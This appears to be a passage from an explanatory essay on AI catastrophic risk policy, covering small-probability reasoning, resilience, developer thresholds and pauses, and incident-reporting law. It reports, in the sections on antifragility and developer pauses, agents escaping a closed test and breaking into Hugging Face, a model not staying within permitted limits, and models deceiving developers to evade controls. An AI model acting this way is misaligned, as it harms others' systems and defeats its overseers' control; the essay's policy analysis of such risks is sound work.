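The same mathematics can justify almost any expense. Nordhaus imagines that the world could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, people should pay even if the chance of a collision is one in 10²⁰.

Yudkowsky called a similar problem "Pascal's mugging". An unarmed stranger demands $5 and threatens to kill a million people by magic if he doesn't get it. If his victim says the chance of this is too small to matter, the stranger can just name a larger number. That number may grow faster than the victim's confidence in the threat falls, so the expected loss can become large enough to matter.

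One solution is to put a finite value on extinction. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion. Deflecting the asteroid for $10 trillion would be worthwhile if the chance of a collision were above 1 in 8,000. If the chance were 1 in 10²⁰, deflecting it would be worth less than a tenth of a cent. But this counts only people alive today. Someone who also counted future generations might still pay to prevent extremely unlikely disasters.

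Another approach is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. But small risks add up. A company could divide a project with a 1 percent risk into 200 steps, each with a risk of 1 in 20,000, and ignore all of them.

Taleb and colleagues ask how far a harm would spread. Nobody can prove that the Loch Ness monster doesn't exist, but if it did, it could hurt only people at Loch Ness. Taleb and colleagues also treat some risks as practically zero because life on Earth has survived trillions of similar natural events. This is reasonable, but it fits poorly with their argument that any chance of an infinite loss outweighs every gain.

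The case for precautions against AI doesn't have to rely on such tiny probabilities. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent. Even if the true chance were a hundredth of that, eliminating that risk would be worth about $3 trillion at the same value per life. It is harder to know whether such estimates are informative and whether a given policy would reduce the risk.

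### Acting on incomplete evidence about AI

In a 2024 law review article, *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Noam Kolt argued that neither markets nor regulators were preparing for rare, society-wide harm from AI. Companies don't pay for most such damage, and the proposals he examined dealt mainly with immediate problems, such as biased decisions. He wanted governments to prepare as they do for pandemics and financial crises. The European Union has since adopted special rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, partly filling the gap he described.

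The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the basic difficulty as an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may choose useless or harmful rules, and those that wait may leave people unprotected.

The dilemma is less severe for measures that governments can easily reverse or that produce some of the missing evidence. A duty to report incidents meets both conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose drastic restrictions, also made reducing uncertainty a major policy goal in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

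In 2026 they explained their opposition in more detail in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They consider a measure extraordinary if it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened, limits companies that wouldn't cause the harm themselves, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A measure needs stronger justification the more of these features it has.

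They argue that restricting access to powerful AI would also fail. Governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons because the weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no similar bottleneck, and they estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones. To stop dangerous abilities from spreading, governments would need ever stricter controls over what people may publish and build.

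Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen *resilience*, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Software companies protected the internet by paying people to find weaknesses, testing their programs automatically and releasing fixes faster, rather than by restricting computers. Governments could guard against biological attacks by requiring companies that make DNA to screen their orders, which would help whether or not an attacker had used AI.

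They admit that this transition could be rough. Teenagers once brought down major websites before defenders caught up, and many hospitals, schools and power grids are still poorly protected. They also accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time to fix weaknesses. If defenders fixed a tenth of the remaining weaknesses each month, six months' notice would let them fix almost half.

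Their case is strongest for misuse that society can survive and learn from. Stronger defences could also make an unrecoverable disaster less likely, but plans for recovery would not help if one happened. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to their 2025 essay, objects to treating some dangers as "speculative" and then giving them low priority. This objection is a good one when the danger is extinction, because stronger evidence might arrive too late to act on.

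### Can AI systems get safer from shocks?

Jin and Lee (2025) want more than resilience. In *Position*, they borrow Taleb's word "antifragile" for systems that improve when something goes wrong, whereas robust systems keep working under stress and resilient ones recover. They argue that a developer who tests a model once, before release, will miss dangers that appear as its users and surroundings change.

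Their mathematical argument compares the real world with an AI system's model of it. The *robustness gap* is how much worse the system does by choosing the best action according to its model instead of the action that is actually best. Suppose a delivery robot can save $10 a trip by taking a short route over a bridge. Its model treats the bridge as safe, but each trip has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collapse that would cost $1 million. The short route loses an average of $90 a trip, so if the longer route has a value of $0, the gap is $90. Thousands of safe trips might only reinforce the robot's error.

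Jin and Lee conclude that such failures are inevitable in complex AI systems. But the theorem they rely on shows only that a system with at least three possible situations and two steps could have false beliefs that lead to disaster, not that every such system does. They use "black swan" for any catastrophe that a system rates as almost impossible or not very harmful, whether or not people expected it.

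Their practical advice doesn't depend on that conclusion. They recommend continuing to test systems after release, looking for new kinds of attack, and allowing small failures in simulations or other controlled settings. Keeping those failures small is difficult. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a closed test, so a developer who deliberately stresses a powerful system also needs to be sure the system is contained.

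### What makes a developer stop?

The largest AI developers have written policies that tie precautions to what their models can do. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" ability in a dangerous field needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" ability also needs them during development. In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks and restricted access to the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

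These thresholds let a company act before anyone is hurt. But they measure only what a model can do, the same limitation that Touzet and colleagues found in most published estimates of AI risk. Touzet and colleagues add that safety cases, like the one Waymo uses, don't have to cover every way harm could happen or estimate how likely each one is. They suggest that developers model the risks first, independent experts check that modeling, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

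OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until August 28. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its permitted limits in internal tests.

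The shelved release is the clearest example of a company acting on a warning sign, because the company stopped it on the basis of tests alone. The pauses came after agents had already broken into other organisations' systems, but both companies treated those break-ins as warnings of something worse, whereas NASA kept flying shuttles despite O-ring damage.

Competition makes it harder for a company to decide against training a risky model. Suppose two companies each plan to train a model with a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. If one cancels, the total risk falls only from about 2 percent to 1 percent, and its rival may take its customers. The two might agree to cancel together even though neither would do so alone.

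Anthropic's policy is an example of this pressure. In 2023, the company promised to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026, it dropped that promise and said it would not necessarily pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor. Anthropic still paused some work that summer, but outsiders can no longer rely on the original commitment.

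In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. These evaluators might have noticed the agents' message board before the attack on Hugging Face. But they could warn the public only if their contracts allowed it, and stop a training run only if the company gave them that power.

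### What does the law require?

Laws differ in whether they respond to warning signs or wait for harm.

| Measure | What triggers it | Who acts first |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own thresholds | A test result | The developer |
| California's incident reports | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic harm | The developer |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Serious concern about a risk across the EU | The European Commission |

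California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report critical incidents to the state. Three of the four kinds of incident it lists require actual harm. The fourth covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was physically hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so the law would probably have required a report only if the attack fit this fourth category.

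The law does not require an independent audit, but developers must describe how they use outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The European Union can act earlier. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about a general-purpose model, test it, and order its developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. These powers will help only if the Commission learns about a danger in time and has the staff to assess it.

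Warnings from near misses are easily lost because a company may have no legal duty to report them. Trout and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of severe incidents and a database for voluntary, anonymous reports, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency that develops technical standards, would host the database.

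### The case against slowing down

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House argued that the United States must win a global race in AI and that heavy regulation would hold it back. President Trump took the same position in September 2026, when he said the country would not be putting on the brakes. If the United States paused and a less careful rival took the lead, the danger could increase.

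Delay could also lead to deaths if AI leads to better medicine. Suppose a year's pause would postpone treatments that save 100,000 people a year. Counting only people alive today, the pause would have to lower the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 80,000 to save more lives than it lost. That is small compared with most estimates of the total risk, but nobody knows whether a year's pause would achieve it. That would depend largely on what developers did with the time and whether their rivals also stopped.

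These arguments are much weaker against incident reports and outside audits, which need not delay a model's release for long. On September 29, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that includes internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it.
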